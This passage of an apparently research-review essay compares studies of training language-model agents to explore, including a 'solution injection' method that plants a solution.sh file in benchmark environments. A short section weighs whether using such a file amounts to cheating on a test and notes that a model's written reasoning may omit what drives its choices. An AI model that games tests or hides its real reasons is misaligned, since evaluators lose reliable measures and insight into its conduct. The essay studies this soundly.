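Training on coverage alone doubled the success rate, although the agent was never rewarded for completing a task. One likely reason is that many checkpoints require a valid action, so the agent learns how the game's commands work. Training on both coverage and task rewards worked best, and it helped even when the agent went straight to the task. In failed attempts, agents trained only on the task repeated actions at a rate of 63.4%, compared with 24.9% for agents trained on both rewards. In one such attempt, an agent trained only on the task spent its last five steps trying to cool a mug in a fridge it wasn't standing next to.

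The ratio of exploration attempts to task attempts needs tuning, much as a bonus coefficient does. In ALFWorld, the best ratio raised the success rate of agents that went straight to the task from 84.6% to 90.5%. With five exploration attempts per task attempt, the rate fell to 79.5%. Exploring too briefly also hurt performance, since notes from either kind of trained explorer made the small model worse when they covered only ten steps.

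To create unfamiliar environments, Ye and colleagues altered ALFWorld by moving objects, changing what an agent had to do before it could use something (for instance, by closing a container that was normally open), or adding objects that resembled the target. Agents trained on task reward alone did much worse in the altered environments. The performance of agents trained on both rewards dropped less, and they did best when they explored first.

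These are new versions of an environment the agents already knew, and the study did not test the agents in a domain outside their training. A designer also needs access to an environment's internal state to list its checkpoints, and must decide which objects are relevant. That is easy in a text game but hard on the open web.

### From phones to desktop computers

In *Learning to Explore*, Hua, Yue and Ren (2026) studied a larger change of environment. They trained agents on AndroidWorld, which has 116 tasks in 20 phone apps, and tested them on OSWorld, which has 369 tasks on desktop computers.

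Researchers who wanted agents to explore only when uncertain told agents trained by four earlier methods to try alternatives in unfamiliar states. Success on AndroidWorld fell in 8 of 12 comparisons, including all three that used LaMer. LaMer trains agents to explore across several attempts, so an agent trained that way doesn't necessarily benefit from exploring more within a single attempt.

In their method, Exploration-Aware Policy Optimization, the agent writes down at each step what it wants to try and what it remembers. A second network rates how useful these notes are for completing the task from the current screen. With $u$ as the rating of the current notes and $u'$ as the rating once the notes include the next screen, the exploration reward is

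$$r_{\text{explore}} = \max\{u,\ \gamma^2 u'\}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, notes rated 0.5 have to improve to a rating above 0.62 before the new screen increases the reward. $\gamma$ is squared because exploring delays the task by at least two steps, one to see the new screen and one to use it. The agent gets this bonus only for information that seems likely to help with the task. Before this training, the agent also learns to undo an action and return to the previous screen, so that it can look around without getting lost.

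The table gives success rates on OSWorld.

| Model size (parameters) | No training | Trained on phones | Trained on desktops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 19.1% | 48.8% | 50.3% |
| 4 billion | 31.4% | 55.3% | 57.9% |
| 8 billion | 34.0% | 60.6% | 64.3% |

Agents trained on phones improved on desktop tasks about 90% as much as agents trained on desktops. This transfer is impressive, but exploration may not be the main cause. Both environments require an agent to read a screen, find the right button and type in the right place, and practice on phones could improve all of these skills. The results lack a comparison with a model trained on phones without the exploration reward and then tested on desktops, which would show how much the reward contributed.

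Some indirect evidence suggests that the exploration reward matters. When Hua and colleagues trained models on desktops without it, the smallest model had a success rate of 23.7% and the largest 48.3%. The phone-trained models beat both, although they had never been trained on the desktop tasks.

However, the study's results for other methods look low. In its experiments, Qwen3-4B trained with ordinary GRPO completed 45.2% of ALFWorld tasks, while Ye and colleagues report 84.6% for the same model, algorithm and environment. The two teams' settings may differ, but such a large gap makes the study's reported advantage over other methods hard to trust.

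### Agents that ignore the answer

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, report the main evidence on the other side. They define environmental curiosity as the ability to notice and investigate something unexpected but relevant. They measure it with a method they call solution injection, in which they put a complete solution into the environment and count how often the agent sees it and how often it opens, runs or otherwise uses it.

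They used three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench contains varied command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified contains real software bugs for the agent to fix. In both, they put the solution in a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents do everyday jobs such as sorting emails through simulated apps, they added a command described in its help text as one that "returns the complete solution to this task". The ranges in the table cover three models.

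| Benchmark | Attempts that saw the solution | Attempts that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The agents ran commands that listed the file or the help text, but mostly ignored it. On AppWorld, the solution raised the success rate of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, only from 40.5% to 43.1%.

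More reasoning helped. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11% of attempts at its lowest reasoning setting and 37% at its highest. Varying the sampling temperature between 0 and 1 made almost no difference, so a simple lack of variety, such as entropy collapse causes, is an unlikely explanation.

Giving agents a dedicated tool for editing files made them less likely to use the solution in every comparison on SWE-Bench. With one version of the agent software, the share fell from 17.4% to 11.3% for gpt-oss-120b. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with such a tool start editing without examining their surroundings. In their results, the tool also raised success rates on the unmodified benchmark, which contradicts their claim that whatever increases curiosity consistently improves ordinary performance.

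### Does this kind of curiosity transfer?

To test transfer between domains, the team fine-tuned two versions of Cohere's Command A Reasoning model, one on successful attempts at command-line tasks and the other on successful attempts at software repair. They tested both versions on both benchmarks. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows how often the model used the solution when it saw it.

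| Test | Training | Saw it | Used it | Used it after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63% |
| Terminal-Bench | Software repair | 72.9% | 47.5% | 65% |
| SWE-Bench | Command-line tasks | 93.9% | 14.8% | 16% |
| SWE-Bench | Software repair | 93.0% | 21.5% | 23% |

Engländer and colleagues go too far in concluding that curiosity does not transfer across domains. On Terminal-Bench, the model trained on software repair used the solution slightly less often overall, but only because it saw the solution less often. Once it had seen the solution, it was at least as likely to use it. The gap on SWE-Bench is larger, but those results come from a single training run. The comparison also omits the model before fine-tuning, so it can't show whether training in one domain raised or lowered curiosity in the other.

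A second comparison gives clearer evidence that narrow training does harm. On AppWorld, a model trained on AppWorld tasks succeeded more often on a single attempt than one trained on the broader set of command-line tasks (44.2% against 34.5%). But it was less likely to use the planted solution at least once in ten attempts (26.9% against 41.5%), and its pass@10 was slightly lower. These results, averaged over three training runs, fit the fall in coverage that Ye and colleagues saw after training on the task reward alone.

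The team also tried to fix the problem with three kinds of fine-tuning:

- They selected attempts in which the agent's first moves were curious, and trained the model to imitate them.
- They removed files partway through an attempt and put them back later, so that the agent had to deal with a changing environment.
- They inserted misleading steps that the model was not supposed to imitate, and trained it to recover from them.

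None of these three fixes made agents use the solution more often. Engländer and colleagues suspect that the usual training examples, which are expert demonstrations, are part of the cause. These seldom contain a result that upsets the expert's plan, so a model that copies them learns to look up what it expects to find. All three fixes still taught by imitation, so their failure is little evidence of whether a reward for exploring, such as the one Ye and colleagues used, would work.

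### Is ignoring the answer a fault?

An agent that finds a file called solution.sh may be right to leave it alone. If the task is a test, copying the answer is cheating, so a model that had learned not to cheat would score badly on a measure that rewards using the file.

Engländer and colleagues checked whether agents were deliberately avoiding the solution. They had a language model classify the attempts in which two of the agents saw the solution but did not use it, based on what the agent wrote in the three turns after each sighting. It found no case in which the agent suspected a trap. The agent said it preferred its own approach in at most 4.9% of these attempts. Its reasoning never mentioned the solution in 50% to 99.6% of them, depending on the model and benchmark, and most of the remaining attempts mentioned it only in passing. The researchers read 50 of the classifications and found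 the supporting evidence correct.

Other results support this. The standard Terminal-Bench instructions already told the agent to investigate every file it discovered, including the one containing the solution. Naming that file README.md, which agents routinely open, made no difference. Asking the agent, when it found the file, whether anything it had seen might be relevant raised gpt-oss-120b's use of the file from 37% to 53%. When the task told gpt-oss-120b to run the file, it did so in 95% of attempts.

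This is good evidence that most agents overlooked the solution rather than rejected it. It isn't conclusive, because a model's written reasoning may not include everything that influences its choice. Training against cheating might lead a model to ignore such a file without mentioning it. The evidence is weakest for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench. In 45% of the cases where it didn't use the solution, it mentioned the solution but made no plan to use it. A fairer test would plant something clearly legitimate to use, such as a colleague's note that a function has moved to another file.

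### How much distance and measurement explain

The five studies differ both in how far the agent moves from its training and in what counts as good exploration.

| Test | Move from training to test | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| PAPRIKA | From nine kinds of game to a tenth | Success at the game |
| LaMer | To new chores in the same kind of house | Success at the chore |
| Coverage reward | To altered versions of the same houses | Success at the chore |
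| Exploration-Aware Policy Optimization | From phones to desktops | Success at the task |
| Solution injection | Between command-line tasks and software repair | Use of an unexpected solution |

Results differ partly because some test environments resemble the training environments more than others do. The best-controlled gains are in ALFWorld, where the new chores and houses closely resemble those used in training. But PAPRIKA and the phone-trained agents also did well in new domains, so similarity to training can't be the whole explanation.

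Whether the agent knows that it is missing information seems to matter more. PAPRIKA's games have different rules, but in most of them the instructions make clear that something is hidden. The bandit instructions even tell the agent to press buttons to collect information. In solution injection, nothing in the task suggests that the folder might contain an answer. An agent can learn to ask good questions about a secret word without learning to notice a file it wasn't looking for.

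The results also depend partly on how exploration is measured. Engländer and colleagues' agents appear to explore well when judged by what they saw, but poorly when judged by what they used. Coverage can count an object once it appears in the game's response to an action, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the agent will use what it found. Ye and colleagues' procedure narrows this gap by making the agent write down its findings before it gets a task.

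Engländer and colleagues also trained their agents differently, without rewarding exploration, so their main result concerns what ordinary training doesn't teach. Ye and colleagues agree with them on that point. The findings conflict only on whether exploration transfers between domains, where the evidence against transfer is limited and the evidence for it doesn't separate exploration from other skills.

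To test the disputed point, researchers could train two copies of a model in household and science games, one on task reward alone and the other on task reward and coverage. Both copies would then repair software in folders that contained useful, legitimate notes. If the second copy opened and used the notes more often, a habit of exploring would have carried over to a new domain.

None of the five studies tested open-ended research, which is a harder case. Nobody can list its checkpoints or plant its answers in advance, so neither the coverage reward nor solution injection would work there without changes.
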